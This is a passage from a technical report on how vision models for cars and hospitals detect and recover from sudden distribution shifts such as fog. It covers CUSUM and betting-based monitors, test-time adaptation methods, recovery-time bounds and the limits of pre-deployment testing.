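| Real rain (ACDC) | 35% | 67% |

Grounding DINO caught every image with artificial drops on the lens but missed about a third of those taken in real rain. Keser and colleagues attribute this to the artificial drops distorting the picture directly, while ACDC's rain images show only the effects of rain on the scene. A test on artificial rain alone would have made the monitor look perfect. Real rain also harms performance, as HRNet's losses on ACDC showed, although the missed images may be the ones with the lightest rain.

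DINOv2 did badly as a monitor, even though it made segmentation networks much more robust in the BRAVO challenge. The two results may have the same cause. If fog hardly changes a network's features, a classifier built on them keeps working in fog, but a monitor built on them has little to detect. The benchmark did not test this explanation.

The monitor's ratings do predict error somewhat. On street scenes from India, a DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes scored 43.6% mIoU overall and 49.4% on the quarter of images that the monitor rated most familiar. A car that used the model only on those images would gain about 6 points of mIoU but would have to drive without the model three-quarters of the time.

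A monitor that passes 95% of ordinary images raises a false alarm on the other 5%. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that averages one every two seconds. A usable monitor has to combine evidence from several images before it warns anyone, which delays the warning.

### CUSUM and the cost of waiting

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a classic method for adding up such evidence, published by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. It needs two distributions for the monitored signal: p, which describes the signal before the shift, and q, which describes it afterwards. For each new value x, the monitor does three things:

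1. It computes log(q(x)/p(x)), which is positive if the value is more typical of the time after the shift and negative if it is more typical of the time before.
2. It adds the result to a running total S, and resets S to zero if the total is negative.
3. It raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold.

In this example, a signal follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear weather, and its mean rises to 1 in fog. The quantity in step 1 is then x − 0.5. The table shows six invented values, with fog starting at the fourth.

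| Image | Weather | Signal x | x − 0.5 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | Clear | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Clear | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | Fog | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Fog | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | Fog | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The reset prevents a long spell of clear weather from building up a large negative total, which the evidence of fog would first have to cancel. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

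delay ≈ log(γ) / D(q‖p)

where γ is the average number of samples between false alarms and D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) when x comes from q. In other words, D is the amount that a typical sample adds to the total after the shift. For bell curves of equal width whose means are δ standard deviations apart, D = δ²/2.

At one false alarm per 10,000 samples, log(γ) is 9.21. To first order, a shift of 1 standard deviation then takes about 18 samples to detect, and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 460. The second figure is too high because, for the smaller shift, a threshold of 9.21 is stricter than necessary and would cause only about one false alarm per 600,000 samples. If the designer lowers the threshold until false alarms do come once per 10,000 samples, the average delays are about 15 and 217 samples, according to a more exact approximation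 by the statistician David Siegmund.

For a camera that takes ten images a second, a delay of 18 images is 1.8 seconds, but one false alarm per 10,000 images is one every 17 minutes, which few drivers would tolerate. Reducing this to one per 100 hours, or 3.6 million images, lengthens the delay only to about 30 images, or three seconds, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the number of images between false alarms. But halving the size of the shift makes the delay four times as long. A designer can therefore shorten the delay more by choosing a signal that reacts strongly to fog than by accepting more false alarms. Even three seconds is a long time on a motorway, as Tesla's last-moment alerts showed.

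These figures assume that the samples are independent, but neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene. Let ρ be the correlation between the signal in one frame and the next, and suppose that it fades by the same factor with each further frame. To first order, the delay is then longer by a factor of

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.9, the factor is 19, and the 18 images become about 350, or 35 seconds of video. A monitor could be somewhat faster if it also used the abrupt change from the last clear frame to the first foggy one. Recording more frames per second would help little, because the frames would be even more alike. If a designer ignores the correlation, the monitor instead raises too many false alarms, because a single odd scene, such as a tunnel, produces dozens of suspicious values in a row.

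CUSUM also requires the designer to know q, and nobody can say in advance how the next shift will look. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace q with a series of bets. Before each new image arrives, the program uses past images to choose a feature that seems to have increased, such as blur. It measures the feature's value f in the new image, subtracts its average m over a calibration set from before the shift, and updates its evidence M:

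M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λ(f − m))

where λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, f − m is zero on average, so M grows by an average of 1 per image whichever feature the program picks. An alarm threshold of 10,000 therefore gives an average of at least 10,000 images between false alarms. If the images really have become blurrier, the second factor is usually above 1 and M multiplies quickly.

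The guarantee is approximate because m comes from a limited calibration set, though 30 examples were enough in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. On three real streams of text or images, monitors that kept adjusting their bets detected shifts faster than fixed monitors did at the same false-alarm rate. The theory assumes independent observations, as CUSUM's figures do.

### Tests for harmful shift

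All these tests react to any change in the signal, even a harmless one. Amoukou and colleagues designed a test that is meant to react only when errors increase. They train a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. They then use labelled data to choose a threshold so that most inputs with a predicted error above it also have a high actual error. In use, the test tracks the share of inputs above the threshold and raises an alarm when that share is clearly higher than in the labelled data.

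The second model does not have to be accurate, since it only needs to rank most of the high-error inputs above the low-error ones. In one experiment, researchers began showing a face classifier more photographs of blond men, a group on which it did badly. The second model explained only about a third of the variation in the classifier's error, but the evidence for a shift built up almost as fast as it would have with the true errors.

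Across thousands of simulated shifts in tables of data such as house prices, the test caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers also tested it on natural shifts in US census data by applying models that predict income in one state to other states and years. There it caught 48% of the harmful shifts, with an average delay of about 430 people, and 2% of its alarms were false. An operator could trust an alarm in that setting, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred, because the test missed about half of them.

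*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which detects harmful shifts by measuring disagreement. D3M generates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all of which fit the training data. On each new batch of inputs, it finds the version whose answers differ most often from the model's own, and raises an alarm if they differ more often than in, say, 95% of ordinary batches. The versions should keep agreeing after a harmless shift but disagree after a harmful one, because it moves inputs into regions where the training data did not determine the answer.

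Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and does not flag harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift. They also acknowledge that varying only the last layer makes the versions too similar, and they add randomness to compensate. The versions still share their earlier layers, so if fog keeps those layers from detecting the pedestrian, every version may predict that the road is empty.

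A few labels can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A stronger model guesses the labels of the 15, and the monitor uses the labelled images to correct the bias in those guesses. The researchers gradually added noise to small photographs until the classifier's error exceeded the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels had raised no alarm by the end of the experiment.

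Even the fastest of the three was 160 steps late, after the classifier had processed another 2,560 images. The researchers had also accepted a high risk of false alarms, up to 25% over the whole run. A stricter limit would have lengthened the delay.

Both Amoukou's and Zhang's tests have a further drawback for sudden shifts, because they track the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model's error jumps from 5% to 40% after T images, and the test tolerates a rise of 5 points in the average. The average does not pass that limit until n further images have arrived, where

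0.35 × n / (T + n) > 0.05, so n > T/6

After an hour of driving in clear weather, a car would have to drive through fog for ten minutes before its average error became too high, even if every error were measured immediately. Restarting the test at the start of each journey would limit this problem but not remove it. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to detect lasting deterioration and that other methods are meant for instantaneous failures. Their test is better suited to a hospital whose patient population changes over months than to a car entering fog.

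### Errors that leave no trace in the images

No test without labels can catch every rise in error, however many images it has. A model f makes errors at the rate

error = Σ p(x) × P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

The model's error rate is the frequency p(x) of each image x multiplied by the probability that the model's answer f(x) is wrong, summed over all images. Without labels, a monitor can estimate p(x) and f(x) but not the probability that the answer is wrong. If only that probability changes, the monitor receives the same data as before.

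For example, suppose 800 of every 1,000 chest X-rays at a hospital show clear lungs, and a model classifies all 800 patients as uninfected. The number of these patients who are infected rises from 20 to 100 when a new variant arrives. If the other 200 X-rays look the same as before, the model's inputs, features and outputs don't change, although it now misses five times as many infections among the 800 patients. Any test without labels that raised an alarm in 90% of such cases would also raise one in 90% of cases where nothing had changed.

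Covariate shift changes the images, which a monitor can detect, so this case seems easier. But the monitor cannot tell from the images and outputs alone whether the change is harmful. In fog, a model trained in clear weather might be right about nearly every blurred shape or wrong about most of them, and its training data doesn't determine which. Raising an alarm at every unfamiliar image will stop cars whose models are still accurate, but ignoring some of those images will sometimes let the model's errors through.

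Assumptions about the shift can partly make up for missing labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that a monitor without labels is not necessarily limited to detecting covariate shift, particularly when its designers can make assumptions about what has changed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a test for one such case, in which the mix of classes changes but each class keeps its appearance. A change in the mix of the model's answers then reveals the shift. The assumption would fail for a variant that also changed how infected lungs look, and a hospital could not check it without labels. Zhang and colleagues criticise unlabelled tests in general because their guarantees depend on assumptions that are difficult to verify.

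With labels, CUSUM can run on the record of right and wrong answers, and it detects a large loss of accuracy quickly. With one false alarm per 10,000 labelled images, the first-order formula gives a delay of about 17 labelled images when accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. When it falls from 95% to 90%, the delay is about 450, or roughly 200 with a better-tuned threshold. A hospital whose radiologists checked ten of the model's X-rays a day would need about three to six weeks to notice the smaller loss.

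## How long does a model stay unreliable?

A vision model can stay unreliable for seconds, for months, or until the conditions that caused the shift end, depending mostly on how its operators change the model. Test-time adaptation can start correcting a camera's model within about two seconds, but it may not remove much of the extra error. Retraining on newly labelled images can remove more, but the labelling alone may take weeks. A correction that goes through a regulator or a recall can take many months.

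### Three routes to a changed model

| Route | What takes the time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time adaptation | Collecting a batch of 64 unlabelled images | 2.1 seconds at 30 images a second; 7.7 hours at 200 X-rays a day |
| Retraining on new labels | Annotating the images | About 5,300 hours of work for ACDC's 1,600 training images |
| Regulated or recalled update | Finding the cause, then developing, checking and installing a correction | Seven months from Tesla's fatal crash to the start of work on an update |

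The hospital waits almost 13,000 times as long as the car for 64 images. Computing the update adds very little to either wait. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed several adaptation methods on a desktop graphics card. After making predictions for a batch of 64 images, TENT took another 56 milliseconds to update the model.

Retraining takes much longer when people must label the new images. At 3.3 hours an image, a team of 20 people working 40-hour weeks would need between six and seven weeks to annotate ACDC's training images. Training on those labeled images recovered about 88% of HRNet's lost accuracy. Street scenes take unusually long to label because every pixel needs a class. For a chest X-ray, the label may need only a laboratory result, which a hospital can get sooner.

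The vehicle cases show no typical duration for the regulated route, and Waymo's cars were still having trouble with floods seven months after the San Antonio incident. Correcting a vision model alone might be quicker, since Tesla's update concerned its monitor and Waymo's problem was a driving decision. A hospital with a locked device usually has to take the regulated route, because a locked device can't adapt at test time.

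### Repairing the normalisation statistics

The simplest test-time adaptation replaces the stored statistics of the normalisation layers with the mean and standard deviation of each new batch. In the earlier example, fog moved a feature's mean from 0 to 2. A batch taken entirely in fog has a mean of about 2, so an ordinary patch of fog is again normalised to a value near 0. A smaller batch gives a less precise estimate of the mean. If the feature's standard deviation is 1, the mean of 64 independent images is typically off by 0.125, and the mean of four by 0.5.

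A batch that contains both clear and foggy images causes a different problem. If half the images are foggy, the mean is 1. The foggy patches are then only half corrected, and the clear patches, which needed no correction, are off by 1 in the other direction.

If the system holds its answers until the batch is complete, the model can apply the correction to every image. But the answer for the first image then takes 2.1 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 30 metres in that time. If the system answers each image as it arrives, the model uses the old statistics for the whole first batch. The hospital has the same choice between an uncorrected answer now and a corrected one up to 7.7 hours later.

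Sreeram and colleagues tested this repair on the most heavily corrupted images in ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 got 18.2% of these images right, compared with 76.1% of unaltered photographs. The repair raised its accuracy to 31.7%, recovering just under a quarter of the loss. But on images blurred to look out of focus, the repair reduced accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%.

### Entropy minimisation

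TENT, published in 2021, also recomputes the normalisation statistics, then adjusts the layers to make the model's answers more confident. For a model that chooses between two classes, let s be the score for "pedestrian" and p the probability the model derives from it. The entropy H changes with the score at the rate

dH/ds = −s × p × (1 − p)

A step that lowers entropy therefore raises a positive score and lowers a negative one. In the earlier example, fog reduced a pedestrian's score to −1, a probability of 27%. If TENT adjusted this output alone, it would lower the score further and make the wrong prediction more confident.

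TENT can still correct such mistakes because all images share the same normalisation layers. If the model is right about most of the other images in the batch, a change to these layers that makes those answers more confident may partly undo the effect of the fog, and so raise the pedestrian's score above zero. If the model is wrong about most of the batch, the shared change is more likely to make the remaining answers worse.

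The model classifies each batch before TENT takes its entropy step, so the first batch gets new normalisation statistics but no other correction. The benefit of later steps builds slowly. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed only one second of extra computing, TENT could adapt on about 18 batches, and the model got 32.1% of those images right, hardly better than the 31.7% from repairing the statistics alone. Over a full run of 781 batches, TENT averaged 42.9%. Eighteen batches are about 38 seconds of video, or almost six days of X-rays.

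### NEO: one correction for all images

NEO leaves the network's parameters alone and corrects only its final features, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into class scores. Fog tends to move these features in a similar direction for every image. NEO estimates the movement from the average features m of the images it has received. For batch number i:

1. It updates the average: m(new) = ((i − 1)/i) × m(old) + (1/i) × (average features of the batch).
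2. It subtracts m from each image's features.
3. It passes the result to the last layer, which gives the answer.

NEO needs no training images because the features of ordinary images should already average about zero. Murphy and colleagues derive this for an idealised network trained to completion on equally common classes. They also found that the subtraction raised the average cosine similarity between the features of clean photographs and those of the same photographs under heavy noise from −0.44 to 0.49. A cosine similarity of 1 means the features point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

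After one batch of 64 images, NEO raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. The error rate fell from 44.4% to 40.8%, leaving more than nine-tenths of the errors, so a model can improve quickly at first and still have most of its unreliable period ahead.

NEO updates the average before the model answers, so a system that waits for the first batch gives no uncorrected answers. But if that batch has only one image, the average equals the image's own features, so subtracting it leaves only zeros and the model gives the same answer whatever the image shows. That first image can still help the model answer later ones.

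Plain NEO also adapts slowly if the shift comes mid-journey, because it weights all past images equally. After an hour of clear driving at 30 images a second, m is an average of 108,000 images. Ten seconds of fog add 300 more, which move it less than 0.3% of the way to its new value. Restarting the average when a monitor raises an alarm would help, but the window would then include the time the monitor takes to detect the shift.

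Murphy and colleagues recognise that plain NEO may not suit changing conditions and propose NEO-Continual, which gives recent batches more weight:

m(new) = (1 − w) × m(old) + w × (average features of the batch)

If w is 0.1, m moves about halfway to its new value after seven batches and 90% of the way after 22. With batches of 64, this takes 15 and 47 seconds for the camera, or about two and seven days for the hospital. A larger w speeds up the correction but makes it depend more on what happened to be in the last few batches.

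### ELaTTA: a separate correction for each image

A method that works on single images avoids the wait for a batch. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, introduce one called ELaTTA. Before deployment, developers pass a sample of training images through the network and find the k directions in which the features vary most. They store these directions as a table V and discard the images. For a new image with features z, ELaTTA considers corrections of the form

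z(corrected) = z + Vp

where p is a list of k numbers. It tries a set of random values for p, calculates the entropy of each resulting answer, and concentrates its next guesses around the values that gave the lowest entropy. After a fixed number of trials, it uses the best correction found.

ELaTTA corrects every image before the model makes a prediction. The version that starts afresh for each image should be as accurate on the first foggy image as on the thousandth, so it has no recovery period in the usual sense. If that accuracy is below the operator's target, the model stays unreliable until the fog lifts.

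Some of the damage is beyond its reach. Let ξ be the amount by which fog has moved an image's features, with a part ξ(in) along the stored directions and a part ξ(out) at right angles to all of them. The squared distance between the corrected features and the clean ones is

‖ξ(in) + Vp‖² + ‖ξ(out)‖²

The choice of p affects only the first term. If ξ(in) has length 3 and ξ(out) has length 4, fog has moved the features by 5, and even the best correction leaves them 4 away from where they started. ELaTTA may not find the best correction, because a confident wrong answer also has low entropy, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

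They report that ELaTTA was competitive with or better than other methods on five image benchmarks. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* reports a separate comparison in which ELaTTA did slightly worse than no adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small altered photographs in ten classes, its error was 44.8%, compared with 41.8% without adaptation. On a version with 100 classes, the errors were 40.0% and 37.4%. The corruptions in that comparison changed gradually, and the paper was presenting a competing method, but the result still suggests that a very short window does not guarantee lower error.

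| Method | What it changes | Images the model answers before any correction |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation repair | Means and standard deviations in the normalisation layers | None if answers wait for a full batch; otherwise the first batch |
| TENT | The same statistics, plus the layers' adjustable parameters | None if answers wait for a full batch, but the first batch comes before any entropy step |
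| NEO | The average subtracted from the final features | None if it starts at the shift and waits for a batch; the correction is negligible at first if m already includes hours of clear images |
| ELaTTA | The final features of each image | None |
| Retraining on labels | Some or all of the network's parameters | Every image until the new version takes effect |

### Forty updates with labels

Labels remove the risk that a method will become more confident in its mistakes. The best measurement of recovery after an abrupt shift comes from a September 2026 experiment in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, which tested a method called AURA with 40 labelled updates. AURA uses a few hundred numbers to represent the changes it can make to a model. It learns in advance how these numbers tend to change over time, predicts their next values during use, and corrects the prediction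 with each new label.

The researchers had trained AURA only on gradual changes. The five abrupt corruptions were pixelation, altered contrast, zoom blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, all at full strength. The table gives the average error for two versions of AURA, which differ in how flexibly they turn the few hundred numbers into changes to the model. The last column is calculated for a hospital that labels ten images a day.

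| Updates after the shift | Labelled images | Error, simpler version | Error, more flexible version | Days at ten labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.0% | 42.4% | 0 |
| 10 | 150 | 27.7% | 23.3% | 15 |
| 20 | 300 | 21.7% | 19.1% | 30 |
| 40 | 600 | 19.4% | 17.7% | 60 |

Error fell by 58%. The first 150 labels accounted for 69% of that reduction in the simpler version and 77% in the more flexible one. The last 300 labels reduced error by only 2.3 and 1.4 points, respectively.

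How long recovery takes depends heavily on the target error rate. The more flexible version reached 25% error within ten updates, but neither version had reached 15% by the end. The results were flattening, which suggests that reaching 15% would have taken many more labels.

Computing again took little of the time. On a related test, AURA took about two milliseconds per labelled image, so 600 images would take little more than a second. The hospital in the table would spend two months collecting those labels. If laboratory results supplied a label for all 200 of its daily X-rays, collecting them would take three days plus the wait for the results.

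AURA's developers consider it best suited to gradual change. After an abrupt shift, its prediction of the next change can be misleading, so they suggest adding a change detector or resetting its internal state. Even an adaptation method that updates continuously may therefore need a way to detect abrupt shifts.

### How recovery complexity is defined

These experiments give recovery times for particular models and images. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, ask how short the recovery could be for any method of a broad kind. They call their measure recovery complexity. It is the number of batches after which the model's excess error stays below a chosen level with high probability:

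τ(ε, δ) = the smallest t such that P(ℓ(θᵤ) − R > ε) ≤ δ for every batch u ≥ t

The condition must also hold for every later batch, so a model that improves for a minute and then deteriorates has not recovered under this definition.

The theory distinguishes between the true loss, which researchers can calculate only with labels, and the proxy loss, such as entropy, which a method can calculate without them. The time needed depends on how well a step that lowers the proxy loss also lowers the true loss. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the direction in which it rises fastest. Zhou and colleagues assume that

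∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α × ‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

If ζ is zero and α is positive, a small enough step that lowers the proxy loss ψ also lowers the true loss ℓ. A larger α means the proxy gives a stronger signal, and a larger ζ means the proxy can point in the wrong direction more often.

Under this and several other assumptions, they prove a lower and an upper bound on recovery time:

τ ≥ c₁ × C / [B × α × (√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²]

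τ ≤ c₂ × [C / (B × α² × ε)] × log((Δ + ε)/ε)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ | Recovery time, counted in batches |
| t, u | Batch numbers, counted from the shift |
| P | Probability |
| θᵤ | The model's parameters when batch u arrives; θ₁ is the original model |
| ℓ | The true loss, averaged over the new data |
| ψ | The proxy loss, averaged over the new data |
| R | The true loss of the model that has the lowest proxy loss among models close to the original |
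| ε | The permitted excess of the true loss over R |
| δ | The permitted probability of exceeding ε on any one batch |
| B | The number of images in a batch |
| C | A factor for correlation between images; 1 if they are independent |
| α | The strength of the alignment between proxy and true loss |
| ζ | The allowance for misalignment |
| Δ | The maximum size of the shift: the average distance by which the old data would have to move to match the new |
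| c₁, c₂ | Constants that depend on δ, the noise in the gradients and the shape of the losses |

The lower bound holds for every method that learns only from noisy averages of the proxy loss's gradient over each batch. It applies when the shift is too large for the original model to meet the target without adapting. The upper bound is for a simple method that makes predictions on each batch with its current parameters and then takes one step to lower the proxy loss. It therefore makes predictions on the entire first batch before it has adapted.

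### What makes recovery slow

If ζ is zero, the lower bound becomes c₁ × C / (2Bα²ε), which matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm and the constants. Halving α makes both bounds four times as large, for the same reason that a poll needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as big.

Zhou and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a single adjustable parameter. Recovery took an average of 19 batches at an α of 0.2, 77 at 0.1, and 322 at 0.05. The simulation confirms the mathematics but does not show how long a real vision model would need to recover.

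With larger batches, a model needs fewer updates to recover but about as many images. In the same simulation, recovery took about 324 batches of one image, 82 of four, 19 of 16 or 6 of 64, which is between 304 and 384 images. Larger batches would therefore not speed up recovery in a car or hospital where the model spends most of its time waiting for images.

Correlated images lengthen recovery. Let ϱ be a mixing parameter between 0 and 1, such that knowing the past can change the probability of any event i steps later by at most ϱ to the power i. The correlation factor is

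C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

If ϱ is 0.25, √ϱ is 0.5 and C is 5, so a batch of 200 correlated images counts as 40 independent ones. If ϱ is 0.81, C is 37 and the same batch counts as about five. These are worst-case values, but they reduce the car's advantage over the hospital. The car's camera delivers images much faster, but neighbouring video frames have much more in common than X-rays of different patients.

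The upper bound depends less on the size of the shift, Δ, than on the target, ε, because Δ appears only inside a logarithm. With ε at 1, doubling Δ from 3 to 6 raises the upper bound by about 40%. Halving ε, which makes the target stricter, at least doubles the upper bound, and it also doubles the lower bound if ζ is zero.

### What counts as recovery

In this theory, a model can recover without coming close to its old accuracy, because R is the loss of the best model that the proxy can reach. Suppose, using error rates in place of losses, that fog raises a model's error from 5% to 40%. If the nearby model with the lowest entropy has an error of 20% and ε is 2 points, the original model counts as recovered once its error falls to 22%, which is still more than four times its rate before the fog. A car maker whose target is 10% would still have an unreliable model, and further updates on the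 same proxy would not help.

The upper bound also requires the misalignment to be small:

ζ / (αμ) ≤ εδ / 2

where μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. With ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, the left side must be at most 0.01. A stricter target or a lower permitted probability of failure therefore demands a better proxy. Zhou and colleagues write that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when this condition fails. Their theorem supports a weaker claim, since it proves that the condition is enough for their own method to recover and leaves open whether another method could do without it.

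They extend the result from one shift to a stream with K shifts over T batches. The share of batches on which the excess error is above the target is at most

δ + (K + 1) × τ / T

With 1,000 batches, ten shifts, a recovery time of 20 batches and a δ of 5%, the model could be unreliable for 27% of the stream, even though it recovers from every shift.

This guarantee is weak for a large, abrupt shift. The proof divides the stream into stretches of nearly constant data and requires Δ to be at least twice J, the largest jump between neighbouring batches. It covers only targets ε above Λ × Δ, where the constant Λ measures how strongly changes in the data can affect the loss. The target must therefore be above 2ΛJ, however long the model adapts.

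This guarantee is weak because, by the theory's own inequalities, a jump of size J can raise the excess loss of a model that never adapts by at most 2ΛJ. A frozen model would therefore meet the same target, apart from any excess loss it had before the shift. The bounds for a single shift do not have this restriction, but they assume that conditions stay the same afterwards, so they could apply to a long drive through uniform fog but would be less useful for a road with scattered fog banks.

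### Adaptation under time limits

Most comparisons of adaptation methods let each method finish its update before the next batch arrives. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods without that wait, using a ResNet-50 and the 15 alterations of ImageNet-C at full strength. In their strictest test of continuous operation, a new batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, and a model that was still updating missed it.

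| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy without a time limit | Batches answered under the limit | Share of all images answered correctly under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 39 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 39 ms | 22.1% | 100% | 22.1% |
| Normalisation repair | 41 ms | 31.7% | 97% | 30.8% |
| TENT | 97 ms | 42.9% | 41% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 49.1% | 25% | 11.5% |

CMF, a newer method that also updates parameters, was the most accurate without a time limit. Under the limit, it processed only a quarter of the batches in time and made fewer correct predictions than the frozen model. TENT also did worse than the frozen model. Normalisation repair ranked first because it was almost as fast as making no correction.

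Late answers can be a problem even if the model responds to every input. In another test, a correct answer counted for half if it took 50 milliseconds in total, and for less if it took longer. TENT's score fell to 6.5%, while normalisation repair scored 28.4%. Across 16 kinds of time limit and 15 alterations, CMF came first in 29 of 240 tests. With a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50, NEO came first in 81 of 225 timed tests, but never without a time limit.

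These limits might not affect a single car. One camera at 30 images a second takes 2.1 seconds to fill a batch of 64, and the slowest method tested needs only 195 milliseconds. The strictest test corresponds to about 53 such cameras sharing one graphics card. When batches arrived at a quarter of that rate, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without a limit. But a car's computer may be slower than a desktop graphics card, and it also has to run other tasks. Sreeram and colleagues found that the ranking changed on a Raspberry Pi, a low-power computer, where methods that update parameters were at a greater disadvantage.

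### When adaptation makes the model worse

A model can stay unreliable indefinitely if each update makes it less accurate. Zhou and colleagues produced this failure with TENT on ImageNet-C. With the images in random order, TENT improved accuracy on all 15 alterations, by 14.7 points on average. They then made neighbouring images increasingly similar, as they are in video, and the average gain fell to 13.7 points, then 3.6. When neighbouring images were most similar, TENT lowered accuracy by 12.7 points and improved it on none of the 15 alterations.

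The measured alignment between entropy and the true loss, α, fell from 0.171 to −0.028, so a step that lowered entropy then tended to raise the true loss. The bounds on recovery time assume that α is positive, so they do not apply to such a stream.

Normalisation can contribute to the failure. If a car follows a bus for a minute, nearly every image in a batch shows the bus. Subtracting the batch's mean removes what the images have in common, including the features that identify the bus as well as the effect of the fog. NEO's average may have the same weakness. Murphy and colleagues report that adapting NEO on images of one class could improve accuracy on the other 999, but that does not show how well the model still recognised the class it had adapted on.

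The strength of the alignment poorly predicted how much TENT helped on different datasets. Accuracy rose by 23.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, where the alignment was only 0.066, but by 14.1 points on CIFAR-100-C, where it was 0.705. The alignment's sign was more informative than its size, but an operator cannot calculate either during use because the true loss requires labels.

Stopping adaptation early can also leave a model less accurate than it was before adapting. A battery-powered device might adapt for a short time and then freeze the updated model to save energy. When Sreeram and colleagues stopped adaptation after one second of extra computing, five of the six methods that update parameters fell to 0.1% accuracy, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The original model would have scored 18.2% without adaptation. The researchers attribute the collapse to normalisation statistics computed from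 too few batches. The sixth method, SHOT-IM, kept the statistics from training and stayed at 32.2%.

A model that has adapted to fog can become unreliable again when the weather clears. If its normalisation layer has learned a mean of 2 in fog, a clear patch with a value of 0 is as far from that mean as a foggy patch was from the old one. This is a second sudden shift, and the model needs time to recover from it too. If fog banks last 20 seconds and an adaptation method needs 47 seconds to make most of its correction, it will spend much of the journey correcting for the wrong conditions.

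Some methods suit only certain image streams. LAME, which is designed for correlated images, did worse than the frozen model in all 240 tests that Sreeram and colleagues ran on images in random order. A hospital whose images arrive in random order could therefore make its model worse by choosing LAME for its good results on correlated images.

Concept shift is even harder to repair without labels. If a virus variant leaves more infected patients with clear lungs, a method that makes the model more confident in "uninfected" makes its predictions for these patients less accurate. Restoring the original parameters would undo this damage, but not the error that the shift caused. The operator would also need labels, or a monitor whose assumptions still hold, to know that the adaptation had failed.

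## Why do tests before deployment miss the window?

Tests before deployment usually measure a model's average accuracy under constant conditions, but the window begins when conditions change. A model can therefore score well in clear weather, and in fog once it has adapted, yet fail in the first minute after the fog arrives. Standard benchmarks seldom measure that minute, although developers are well placed to do so because in a test they have the labels and can decide when the change happens.

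### Conditions outside the test set

A test set contains only the conditions its makers thought of. ACDC has categories for fog, night, rain and snow, but none for smoke, floodwater or dark traffic signals, which were the hazards in the Zoox and Waymo cases.

Adding categories helps only up to a point. If a car maker describes driving conditions by six factors, such as fog, rain and the height of the sun, and gives each factor five levels, there are 15,625 combinations. With 500 test images for each and ACDC's 3.3 hours of annotation per image, labelling would take about 26 million hours. A simulator labels its own images, which avoids this work, but somebody still has to name the six factors. Sreeram and colleagues consider it infeasible to cover all real-world conditions, even for safety-critical systems trained on every shift their developers anticipate.

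Tests that cover only a few conditions can miss differences between models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers that began the last stage of training. When they compared two of the copies, calibration was nearly identical on the four types of camera in the training data but markedly different on a fifth type. A clinic that tested only the four familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either copy.

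### Conditions the model already knows

Some test conditions also appear in the model's training data. Large pretrained networks may have trained on foggy web photographs, and developers often add artificial fog or blur to their training images, a practice called augmentation. A good score in fog is then weak evidence of how the model would perform in smoke.

Tests before deployment tend to overstate how reliable a model will be after a sudden shift. Developers put the conditions they can think of into both the training data and the test, and the sudden shifts that do the most damage are likely to be missing from both. To measure how a model performs in unfamiliar conditions, developers have to deliberately keep at least one condition out of training. This is simple with artificial fog but very hard with billions of web images, because nobody can search them for every kind of haze.

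### One condition at a time

ImageNet-C never combines two alterations in one photograph. On a road, fog may arrive at dusk, or low sun may strike wet tarmac.

*SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues, presents a large set of simulated driving scenes that includes combinations of weather and time of day. A segmentation network that they trained on clear daytime scenes scored 83.6% mIoU in those conditions, 62.4% in daytime fog and 42.8% on clear nights. These figures don't determine its score on a foggy night, which would be 21.6% if the two losses add up, or 31.9% if each condition removes a fixed fraction of the score. SHIFT contains foggy nights, but its main results table reports different weather conditions only for daytime and darkness only for clear weather.

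The strength of each condition usually stays fixed as well. Sun and colleagues found that earlier driving datasets consist of short sequences in which conditions hardly change. The longest sequence in the real-world datasets they compared lasts 106 seconds. Researchers can use such footage to compare clear roads with foggy ones, but it does not show a car driving from one into the other.

### Averages over the whole test

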